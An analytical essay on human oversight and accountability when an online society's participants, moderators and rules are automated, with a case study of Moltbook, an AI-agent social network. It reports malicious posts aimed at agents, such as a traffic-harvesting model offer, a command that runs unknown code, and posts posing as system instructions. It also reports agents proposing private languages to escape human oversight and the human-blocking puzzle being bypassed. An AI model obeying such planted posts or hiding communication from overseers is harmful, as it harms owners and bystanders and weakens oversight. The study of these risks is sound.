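# Human oversight when an online society's participants, moderators and governance are all automated

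## What human oversight and accountability require

Human oversight of an automated system means that people check how the system behaves and have the power to correct it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. People held public officials and estate stewards accountable long before computers existed. Human oversight of automated systems is a newer concern, and writers on it often have a single system in mind, such as a weapon, an autopilot or a program that scores loan applications. Both oversight and accountability are now harder to secure in some online societies because software fills every role, including the roles in which people used to keep watch.

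A discussion site could be fully automated. Its members would all be AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting or buying, towards a goal without a person approving each one. Another AI model would moderate the site by deleting posts and banning members, and a program would count the members' votes and rewrite the rules to match. Moltbook, a social network of AI agents with an AI moderator, comes close to this. If one agent posted a private person's home address next to a false accusation, other agents repeated it, and the moderator found no rule against it, who would notice, and who would have to answer to that person?

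### Three layers of an online society

An online society has three layers. Participants act in it, moderators enforce its rules case by case, and governance makes and changes the rules. On an ordinary site, people work in all three layers, so someone in any of them may notice a problem. A member can report a post. A moderator who receives forty similar reports in a week can see a pattern that no single member knows about, and can tell the rule-makers that a rule is missing.

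If software takes over only one of the three layers (participants, moderators or governance), people in the other two still catch many problems. Human members complain when an automated moderator deletes the wrong thing, and some go to a journalist or a court if complaining fails. Human moderators on a site full of AI agents read at least some of what the agents write. Automating all three layers removes all of these people, along with the reports and complaints they passed between layers.

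The people who remain are all outside the society. They include the agents' owners (the people or firms that set agents up and send them in), the platform operator (the person or company that runs the site and can switch it off), the developers of the underlying models, and bystanders such as the person in the example. Some of them have considerable power, but because they don't take part, they won't come across problems in the ordinary course of things. On older, human-run sites, members scroll past abuse and moderators fall behind, but people still notice some problems just by taking part. In a fully automated society, someone has to arrange for people to notice them.

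### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and level, though writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably. Control acts on a system before or while it runs, through operational means such as a programmed limit, a sealed test environment or an off switch. Oversight works at the level of policy and management, or after the fact through audits, appeals and liability for harm. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects and repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control. For example, an alarm that alerts an engineer to odd behaviour can prevent a failure only if the engineer can also switch the system off.

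On the discussion site, a cap of ten posts an hour for each agent is a form of control, and so is a filter that blocks anything resembling a street address. Both are preset limits, rules that people fix in advance and machines apply. The platform operator would exercise oversight by reading the deletion log once a month.

Preset limits work well where designers can say beforehand what must never happen. Engineers can do this for a car's fuel injector, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Control theory, on which Manheim and Homewood draw, requires a well-understood system and enough feedback from it, and a society of agents that can write anything about anyone is much less well understood. Preset limits will miss some failures there, and somebody has to find them. More frequent audits don't help if the auditor cannot tell a wrongful deletion from a proper one. This is why Manheim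 and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one indispensable part of oversight.

They also suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the site's reviewers look at half of all posts, recognise 40 per cent of the harmful ones among them, and can undo the damage in half of those cases. If harmful posts are spread evenly, supervision deals with one in ten of them (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). Remediation is easy to forget, but it isn't always possible. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can recall an address that others have already copied.

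Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One manager may describe it as a machine plus separate oversight, another as a single system with a built-in control. An AI moderator likewise looks like an overseer if the system is taken to be only the member agents, but to a person outside the society it is part of the automated system, and that person still has to ask who checks the agents and the moderator together.

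### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a human overseer actually reduces risk. They arrived at four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This fails when the stop button does not work.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would help. This fails when a warning appears and the operator has only a few seconds to work out what it means.
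- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. This fails when supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. This fails when a racist supervises a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, which they summarize as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." On this account, an overseer who could not have known, or could not have acted, is neither effective nor to blame. People in that position may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone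 crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers feel, but it doesn't settle what their obligations are.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. They do distinguish sham options from unattractive ones. A button that halts an entire production line is a real option, however costly. By the same reasoning, a platform operator whose only remedy for a bad post is to switch off the whole site has causal power, but will probably be reluctant to use it.

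In practice, people appointed to oversee an automated system sometimes have no power to change it. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

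Fitting intentions are perhaps the easiest condition to overlook, because an overseer can lack them without any malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both monitor hiring software for unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable. An operator whose income depends on a busy site faces a similar conflict whenever the safe course is to slow the site down.

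Oversight is meaningful when somebody can see, understand and change what the system does in time to make a difference. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person guarantees little when the system runs at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Most societies of software run this way. Even when systems run at human speed, the evidence on how well people oversee them is discouraging.

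### Who has to answer

An overseer who meets all four conditions may still owe nobody an explanation. The most useful definition of accountability here comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever hears the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose these itself. Ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister. But Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

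Publishing everything does not meet this definition, because openness gives a forum material to examine but does not create the forum. The discussion site could make every post, deletion and rule change public, and still nobody would be obliged to reply to the person in the example.

Someone can also be accountable for work they did not oversee. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer was not supervising at the time, because the liability comes from the employer's position. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of accountability across several disciplines, describes related ideas in other fields. A military commander may have to give an account because of rank rather than any particular task, and management charts often distinguish the people who do a piece of work from the one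 person who is ultimately accountable for it.

The reverse case, oversight without accountability, is just as common. The founder of the discussion site might read the logs every night and remove whatever looks dangerous. That is oversight, possibly very good oversight, but the founder is accountable to nobody if no court, regulator or membership can demand an explanation. Manheim and Homewood likewise caution that their framework sets out what meaningful oversight needs but does not guarantee accountability.

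Cranefield and Oren take seriously the idea that software could answer for itself, and illustrate it with an invented earthquake relief operation. A delivery robot arrives hours late, and the human operator questions it. The robot reports that it met an unmapped obstacle and did not request a new aerial survey because its rules allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all the robots. This exchange contains an account, questioning and a judgement, and the system works better afterwards.

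A person still asks the questions and changes the rule. When several drones break down because their maintenance was postponed, a human supervisor traces the fault to the operator who ordered the delay. Explanations like this could help people understand what agents have done. But a robot has no money to compensate an injured person, so unless a person or firm is responsible for paying, the injured person gets an explanation but no compensation.

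### When nobody is to blame, and when the wrong person is

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) coined the title phrase for harms that nobody controlled enough to be fairly blamed for. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do. Users who follow the manual are responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it. This division breaks down for machines that learn, because their behaviour changes in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building had told the lift to do it. Software agents also act outside what Matthias calls the "observation horizon" of their creator, who may learn of a fault only much later. An owner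 whose agent posted the address at three in the morning is in this position.

The size of the gap depends on what one means by responsibility. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that the two have different requirements. Liability for civil wrongs and strict liability (which needs no fault) require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can therefore make an owner pay for the post even if the owner deserves no blame for it. It cannot punish the owner as easily; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

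People may also be responsible for earlier choices. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Nearly twenty years later, in an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. On that view, much of the problem is the power of such companies, which a better theory of blame would not fix.

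Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own answer has two conditions, first developed for autonomous weapons. One, which they call tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to change when those reasons or the relevant facts change. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A moderation model could fail in the same way. If most of the abusive posts in its training data were full of swearing, it might learn to remove swearing but allow a politely worded post that contains someone's home address.

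The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. In the weapons case, programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer but overrate the machine. This leaves a responsibility gap even though every role is filled. Model developers and agent owners could easily split understanding and responsibility in the same way in an online society.

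Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver who can't control the car is still responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. By the same reasoning, people could in principle keep an all-software society under meaningful human control by designing it carefully and confining it tightly, even if it had no human members or moderators. This is a serious argument against concluding that such a society lacks human control just because no people take part in it.

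The test is hard to apply because its tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must respond to. If a site has ten thousand owners, many of their instructions will conflict, and somebody has to decide which ones count. Passing the test also does not make a system good, since a commander may have full control of an indiscriminate weapon while knowingly using it in an unlawful attack.

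In a responsibility gap, there is nobody to blame for a harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents in which the wrong person was blamed. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

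*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how ten sailors died in August 2017 when the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Nobody who had developed or deployed the original faced any known consequences.

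A rule that some human must always be responsible can close a responsibility gap but create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. To tell whether a person can fairly be held responsible, Crootof and colleagues ask whether they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An owner who gave a single agent a few lines of instructions and then left it running overnight would probably not meet this test.

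### What the human is for

Legislators often require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision process, but rarely specify what that person should achieve. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine purposes. The most familiar is to correct plain errors, bias, or decisions that ignore someone's circumstances. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found 93 per cent of those accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the error rate was lower but still 44 per cent.

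A person may also provide resilience, by taking over or stopping the system in an emergency, or justification, by giving reasons that those affected can contest. Some defend human involvement as a matter of dignity, arguing that a machine's verdict treats a person as an object. Others want someone to be liable. A human can also add friction by deliberately slowing a process. For instance, regulators could require human approval of individual high-speed trades. The remaining purposes are to preserve jobs, help users deal with the system, and act as a "stand-in", a visible sign that something has been done, whether or not it has. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins.

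These purposes can conflict. Someone hired to slow a system down will look like a failure to anyone measuring efficiency, and someone kept on to absorb liability need not be competent. Knowing that a site has a human in the loop is therefore not very informative. Some of the purposes also no longer have their usual person to protect in a society of AI agents, since on most views an agent has no dignity to injure when its post disappears. Correction, resilience, friction and liability matter as much as before, mainly for the sake of people outside the society.

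### Four questions for any automated society

The conditions for oversight and accountability reduce to four questions. Each layer needs to be checked against all four, because an operator may have firm control over moderation but none over how the rules change.

1. Can a person see what is happening? Records must exist, and they must reach someone who has a reason to look at them.
2. Can that person understand it? Reading a million posts is no help to someone who cannot tell which of them are failures, or why they occurred.
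3. Can that person change it in time? The time it takes to notice, understand and act has to be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to become irreversible. Where it cannot be, people must have set the limits beforehand.
4. Can others make an identifiable person or firm answer for it? This takes a forum with the right to ask and some prospect of consequences, and fairness requires that whoever takes the blame had real control. Having to answer can also keep an overseer's intentions in order, though Sterz and colleagues warn that it may do the opposite: overseers who must file a report each time they override the machine may stop overriding it.

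## Moltbook: a social network of AI agents run by an AI moderator

Moltbook is a discussion site where, officially, only AI agents may post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and had his own agent moderate it, so participation and moderation, though not governance, were automated from the start. People could read everything but were not supposed to take part. By 2 February the site claimed 1.5 million agents (Euronews, 2026). Several groups of researchers copied its public posts over the following weeks, which makes it possible to check what people could see on the site and what they could have done about it.

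### How the site worked

An owner first set up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and lets the agent read files, install add-ons and run commands. The owner told the agent to follow a page of instructions on Moltbook, then claimed the agent by posting a message on X. After that, the agent identified itself with an API key, a long password that software sends with every request.

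Owners shaped their agents mainly through text files. According to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), one file described the agent's personality, another listed its recurring tasks, and a third held what it should remember between sessions. Some owners probably specified a great deal, while others left most of it open.

A timer, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat, then woke the agent at intervals. At each check-in, the agent read new content, posted, commented or voted depending on its instructions and the model's output, and went idle again. No person had to do anything between the timer and the published post. Schlicht put the interval at about 30 minutes. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the instruction file Moltbook gave to agents set a minimum of four hours. The difference matters for judging whether owners could have kept up.

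Posts went to topic boards called submolts. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small hierarchy on each board: an owner who created it, moderators who could pin or feature posts and enforce local norms, and ordinary members. Everyone could vote on posts to rank them, and agents could sort their feeds by "hot", "new" or "top", but only whoever controlled the site's code and database could change the site itself.

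Owners saw little of this unless they went looking. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw by default hides an agent's background check-ins from the owner's chat window, including messages that nothing needs attention, and shows only explicit alerts. An agent could therefore argue on Moltbook for a week without its owner noticing, even though its posts were public.

### Clawd Clawderberg

A profile in Fortune (2026) describes Schlicht watching his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, build Moltbook from scratch; he did not write the site's code himself. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that he had bought a new computer for the agent and named the agent in tribute to the chief executive of Meta, which later bought the site.

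Schlicht then handed the agent the daily running of the site, including announcements, greetings for new agents and moderation, according to Euronews's summary of his interview with NBC News. He could still overrule the agent or switch it off, but he could only overrule decisions he knew about. Complaints were unlikely to reach him because the members who lost posts were agents, and their owners probably did not know the posts had existed.

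It is hard to judge how well Clawd Clawderberg moderated. 10a Labs downloaded the posts in its dataset on 12 and 13 February, so anything the moderator had already deleted is probably missing. An auditor would need the deletion log to work out what share of the bad posts the moderator caught and how many harmless ones it removed.

### The open database

The site's first serious failure was in its database. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosting service that gives each customer a key that is visible in visitors' browsers. This is safe if the customer sets rules about which records a visitor may read. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could access the whole database, including every agent's secret API key.

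The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found this and contacted Schlicht. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) reports that O'Reilly sent instructions and heard nothing for a day, although two short database commands would have fixed the fault. 404 Media confirmed it by altering the account of O'Reilly's agent, with his permission, and published the story on 31 January.

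The security company Wiz found the same fault independently, within minutes of starting to browse the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives a timetable of the repair, in Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz first contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed keys and email addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook's team closes the first group of tables |
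| 1 February, 00:13 | The team closes private messages and votes |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | The team blocks editing |
| 01:00 | The team closes the last exposed tables |

The repair took a little over three hours from Wiz's first message. By then the database had exposed 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other companies' services. Anyone who copied an agent's key could post in that agent's name. This damaged accountability as well as privacy, because an owner whose agent had published something harmful while the keys were exposed could plausibly claim that a stranger had written it.

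Moltbook then went offline, and its operators reset every agent's key. Li does not name the person who shut the site down, but they must have had access to the servers. Li says the shutdown lasted about 44 hours, but the listed start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere, Li dates the start to 1 February. That date would fit both the 44-hour figure and the data from 10a Labs, which include posts from the evening of 31 January.

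The keys were the agents' only means of logging in, as BeyondMachines points out, so the reset locked them all out. Each owner had to notice the lockout and reconnect their agent by hand. For the first time since its owner had sent it to the site, each agent briefly needed a person's decision before it could post.

People could intervene in Moltbook, but nearly all the recorded interventions were to tables, keys and servers. In one exception, Wiz edited a post to prove that strangers could, then could not change it back because the team had blocked editing, so the team deleted the post some hours later. A shutdown was a reasonable remedy for a fault in the whole database, but it would have been a blunt one for a single bad post. The people who discovered the fault were outsiders with no duty to look for it.

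### What the agents posted

The fullest survey of harmful material, by 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model first separated benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into toxic posts (open harassment), manipulative ones (covert pressure, such as false authority or urgency) and malicious ones (scams, password theft, harmful commands). It classed 18.28 per cent of all posts as harmful in one of these ways, and 1.48 per cent as malicious. Staff checked a sample of about 400 posts by hand, and a security specialist reviewed the posts flagged as malicious.

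About seven in ten of the harmful posts were classed as manipulative, the category where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Its definition included "anti-human" rhetoric and appeals to fear, and some of that must have been role-play, since agents on the site often posed as rebellious robots. Without the manipulative category, the harmful share falls to about 5 per cent, which is the more reliable figure.

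The malicious posts were mixed in with ordinary technical talk. One offered agents free use of an expensive AI model if they sent their requests through a particular server, whose operator could then have read everything they sent and received. Another invited agents to join a "hospital" by running a single command, which would have run unknown code on the owner's computer. A person skimming the boards could easily take either for a helpful tip, so people who could read the posts did not necessarily understand them. Some posts may have been even harder to understand, since researchers have studied Moltbook posts in which agents proposed private languages, partly to escape human oversight.

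At 16:06 on 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts within one minute. It and a similarly named account, probably controlled by the same operator, published 7,179 posts that day. Some were disguised as system instructions telling other agents to upvote and follow. In early February, Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a puzzle before posting. The puzzle was meant to admit agents and keep people out, but a person could get past it by giving the puzzle to a language model.

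Li traced 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to 5 February, to four accounts, which wrote nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their share of comments then fell to half a per cent. In the abstract, Li attributes the fall to an intervention by the platform but does not say whether a person or Clawd Clawderberg made it.

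### Which accounts were people?

It matters for accountability how much of this people wrote or ordered themselves. Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to find out from the timing of posts. An agent running on its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1.

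Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the autonomous range, 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced range and 29.9 per cent in between. Among all accounts that had posted, 82 per cent had too few posts to classify.

These shares are very uncertain. Li's version from five days earlier, which used fewer posts and a slightly different method, put the autonomous share at 26.5 per cent and the human-influenced share at 36.8 per cent. In the later version, the autonomous share ranges from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent depending on the days examined. The method could not be tested against accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, because nobody had a set of them.

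An autonomous agent might also post unevenly because it can stay silent at any check-in. If it posts at random at a fixed share *p* of its check-ins, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of them therefore scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no person intervened. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous.

The shutdown is a worse problem. If an agent posts every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it, that one long gap raises its score from 0 to about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Li lists removing gaps of under a second as a processing step, but does not mention removing the shutdown. If the gap stayed in, the method would have counted some of the most regular agents on the site as human-influenced.

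Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind them. But the overall figure matches the earlier version of the study, while the later version gives 54.8 per cent. Elsewhere Li explains a rise in autonomous accounts after the restart by saying that agents on timers came back first because they didn't need reconnecting, which contradicts both the check and the reset of the keys. The accounts that returned early surely had attentive owners, but this doesn't show that the owners dictated their agents' posts.

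Li's findings on particular cases are more reliable. Li traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. One of the six, agents' fond talk of "my human", echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's instruction file. Platformer also reported that several widely shared screenshots were fakes. People probably produced a good part of what alarmed the public in those weeks, though nobody can reliably estimate the percentage.

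### Could people have kept watch?

Human oversight of Moltbook by the agents' owners may be feasible despite the site's size, depending on how often the agents check in. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. If every agent checked in 48 times a day and its owner spent ten seconds reviewing each check-in, the reviews would take about 11.7 hours a day (88 × 48 × 10 seconds), which nobody would do. At the four-hour interval in Moltbook's instructions, each agent would check in only six times a day, and the reviews would take about an hour and a half.

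The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading because Moltbook set no limit on registration and many registered agents never posted. Wiz notes that anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple program. Li counted 55,932 accounts that did post and identified 18,651 owners, which suggests about three active agents per owner. With three agents, the daily check takes 24 minutes at Schlicht's interval and three minutes at the four-hour one, so a typical owner with active agents could have managed it.

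Some owners, however, ran many agents. In the first part of the data, nearly a third of agents belonged to groups whose members had almost identical names, and the largest group had 167 members. If one person ran all 167, checking them would have taken nearly three hours a day at the slower rate and more than 22 at the faster. Even a conscientious owner with three agents would mostly have been reading posts that were already public. To stop a bad post before it appeared, the owner would have had to approve every post, which would have defeated the purpose of sending an agent.

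The moderator's job looks more manageable than one might expect. The 10a Labs data contains 228,684 posts from 17 days, or about 13,450 a day. At 30 seconds per post, reading them would take 112 hours a day, so 14 people working eight-hour shifts could have read every post.

Comments and bursts of posting add to the volume. Li puts the number of comments at 3.86 million in 14 days, or about 276,000 a day. The number of posts is also uncertain. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled a month of Moltbook data from ten public collections for *MoltNet* and found 356,389 posts on 9 February alone that "minted" a home-made digital token. 10a Labs counted fewer posts than that in its entire period, so either its collection missed most of these posts or the site had removed them by then. The table shows what each kind of reading would have taken.

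| What people would read, at 30 seconds each | Items a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Every post, average day in the 10a Labs data | 13,450 | 14 |
| Every post, average day in the data of Feng and colleagues | 31,600 | 33 |
| Every comment, average day | 276,000 | about 290 |
| Every post on 9 February | 371,000 | about 390 |
| Every post on 9 February except token minting | 15,000 | 16 |
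| Only the posts that 10a Labs classed as harmful | 2,460 | 3 |

The bursts are the easier part. Each minting post carried the same snippet of code, so a simple text filter could have set them all aside and left people with roughly an ordinary day's reading. Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts would have taken almost 42 hours to read one by one, but a person would have understood the problem after reading three. A preset limit would have been quicker still. The cap of ten posts an hour imagined for the discussion site above would have held that account to ten, but without a limit on new accounts, its operator could have registered more of them.

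Comments are harder to review, since reading them all would have taken nearly a hundred people a day, even at ten seconds each. A site could reasonably have people read only a sample, plus any comments that a filter or a member had flagged. They would miss some problems, and a filter no better than the 10a Labs classifier would send moderators many posts that were only performative.

Schlicht could not have read everything alone in the first week, and few founders would hire 14 moderators for an experiment that is a few days old. But he could have let agents in more slowly, limited how fast they posted, and looked at flagged posts himself. 10a Labs found about 200 malicious posts a day, which would take less than two hours to read. A small company could not have read every comment, but it could have had people review posts. Schlicht chose not to, and the choice was easier because an agent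 would do the job for almost nothing.

### Complaints from agents, and two meanings of control

Moltbook has no human members, but perhaps the agents themselves could have raised the alarm about the flood of token posts. To see whether they did, Feng and colleagues searched 160 boards unrelated to digital tokens for posts discussing the flood in ordinary language. They found 886, of which 305 (34 per cent) were complaints. Most of the complaints were blunt, such as a protest that "every other post" was minting spam, and some came from boards that the flood had not reached.

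This is real norm enforcement, and it resembles what human members do. However, the 34 per cent is a share of the posts that mentioned the flood, so it does not show how often agents objected when they came across a minting post. The site had hundreds of thousands of minting posts, and most must have passed without comment. The complaints reached other agents, and possibly Clawd Clawderberg, but did not oblige anyone to act.

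Spam also disrupts members' own activity. An agent has much less reason to object to a post that harms only someone outside the site, such as the person whose address appears in the example above, unless its model or its owner's instructions make it object.

People interested in these agents meant different things by "control". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared 698 threads from two Reddit forums, whose members are people. On r/openclaw, for users of the agent software, control meant limits on what an agent may do, such as permissions, spending caps and ways to undo a mistake. On r/moltbook, it had more to do with whether an agent had really written a post, whether to trust the post, and who was responsible for it.

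The statistics behind this are coarse. Shi and DiFranzo sorted all the threads into three computer-generated topics, and one analyst decided which theme each topic stood for. In the shared model, 79 per cent of the r/moltbook threads fell under "reliability and execution risk". That theme is not obviously about trust or identity, so the contrast depends heavily on their reading of the threads. Still, the two meanings differ in practice. Even if every owner on Moltbook had kept their agent within strict limits on their own computer, the boards would still have had no human moderator.

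### Puppets and their strings

Some commentators concluded that there was no society of agents to oversee. A commentary from WBUR (2026) argues that "humans pull the strings on Moltbook" while trying to hide it. It describes people who registered hundreds of bots and made them talk to one another to promote a topic, and others who got around the rules and posted directly. On this view, Moltbook needed no new kind of accountability, only for someone to find the person behind each account and hold that person responsible.

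This fits the Hackerclaw flood, and probably most of the famous posts. 10a Labs also accepts much of it, since people write the files that shape every agent, but argues that once agents read and respond to each other, instructions can spread through the site and produce outcomes "that no single human directly controls".

For example, someone could post the offer of free AI access to spy on whoever accepts it. Another person's agent, told only to look for ways to save money, could read the post overnight, change its own settings and recommend the offer in a comment. A third person's agent could then follow the recommendation without ever seeing the original post. The person who posted the offer is to blame for the trap, but the second person's agent helped spread the harm even though its instruction was harmless. Identifying who posted the offer would not, on its own, settle how to stop agents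 from passing it on or who should compensate the third person.

How often this happened on Moltbook is unknown. 10a Labs measured how much dangerous material agents could encounter, but not what they did afterwards. Other findings suggest that agents had few long exchanges in which they could lead one another astray. In Li's data, nearly 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post and went no further, and agents returned each other's comments about 1 per cent of the time. However, reading a single harmful instruction could still be enough to lead an agent astray.

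Some evidence suggests that the agents affected each other. Feng and colleagues found that popular agents tended to post more after their most successful post, and that threads with early hostility were more likely to contain hostility later. Both are correlations, and a contentious topic could produce the second without any influence between agents. Controlled experiments on groups of agents can test such effects more directly. For now, the puppet view is the better explanation of what made Moltbook famous, but it is not a sufficient basis for oversight, because agents could spread harm that their owners did not intend.

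Even when a person did direct an agent's actions, that person could be hard to find. The claiming procedure tied an agent to an account on X, but Li found that 31 per cent of the owners' accounts had no followers, which suggests that people had created many of them just for Moltbook. An investigator who traced a harmful post to one of these accounts would have a username and perhaps an email address.

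The people who questioned Schlicht in those first weeks were mostly journalists and security researchers. They are a forum in Bovens's sense, and publicity has consequences, but they couldn't compel him to explain a particular deletion or compensate anyone.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum, and a Meta spokesperson said the Moltbook team would join the company's Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running. In early June it listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them, about 7 per cent, as verified by a human owner. Courts and regulators can question a large company like Meta more easily than an individual founder. Meta also changed the terms of service, which now make owners responsible for their agents' conduct.

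## Making owners answer for what their agents do

Shapiro (2026), in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, reports that Moltbook's original five short rules held AI agents responsible for the content they posted and expected their owners to monitor and manage them. Calling an agent responsible gave an injured person nobody to claim compensation from. The owners' duty to monitor was more substantial, but owners who neglected it did not take on full legal liability.

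Meta replaced Moltbook's rules within days of buying the site in March 2026. Under the new terms, agents have no "legal eligibility" to use the service, and each owner agrees to be "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, this applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and regardless of intent. An owner can no longer answer a complaint from Meta by saying that the agent acted without instructions. The minimum age for an account is 13, so the responsible owner may be a child with no savings.

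### What the terms settle, and for whom

These terms are a contract between the owner and Meta. The person in the opening example, whose home address an agent posted, never agreed to them. Such a contract does not normally take away a third person's right to sue either party, and it may not give that person a new claim. The clause mainly affects dealings between Meta and the owner. Meta can close the owner's account, and if a court ordered Meta to pay for an agent's post, Meta could argue that the owner should bear the cost.

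Meta accepts very little responsibility in return. The terms disclaim any guarantee that what agents write is accurate, complete or reliable, and users agree not to let it replace their own judgement. Meta keeps only the liability that the law imposes regardless of the contract. It would probably still be liable for a fault in its own systems, like the open database of January 2026. It is less likely to be liable for a harmful post, at least in the United States, where federal law shields websites from most liability for content that others supply.

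X, the social network through which owners claim their Moltbook agents, changed its terms on 9 October 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) told users that they are responsible for their use of its services, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The January version already covered prompts and outputs (ConductAtlas, 2026), so the new wording extends users' responsibility to the actions the software takes for them.

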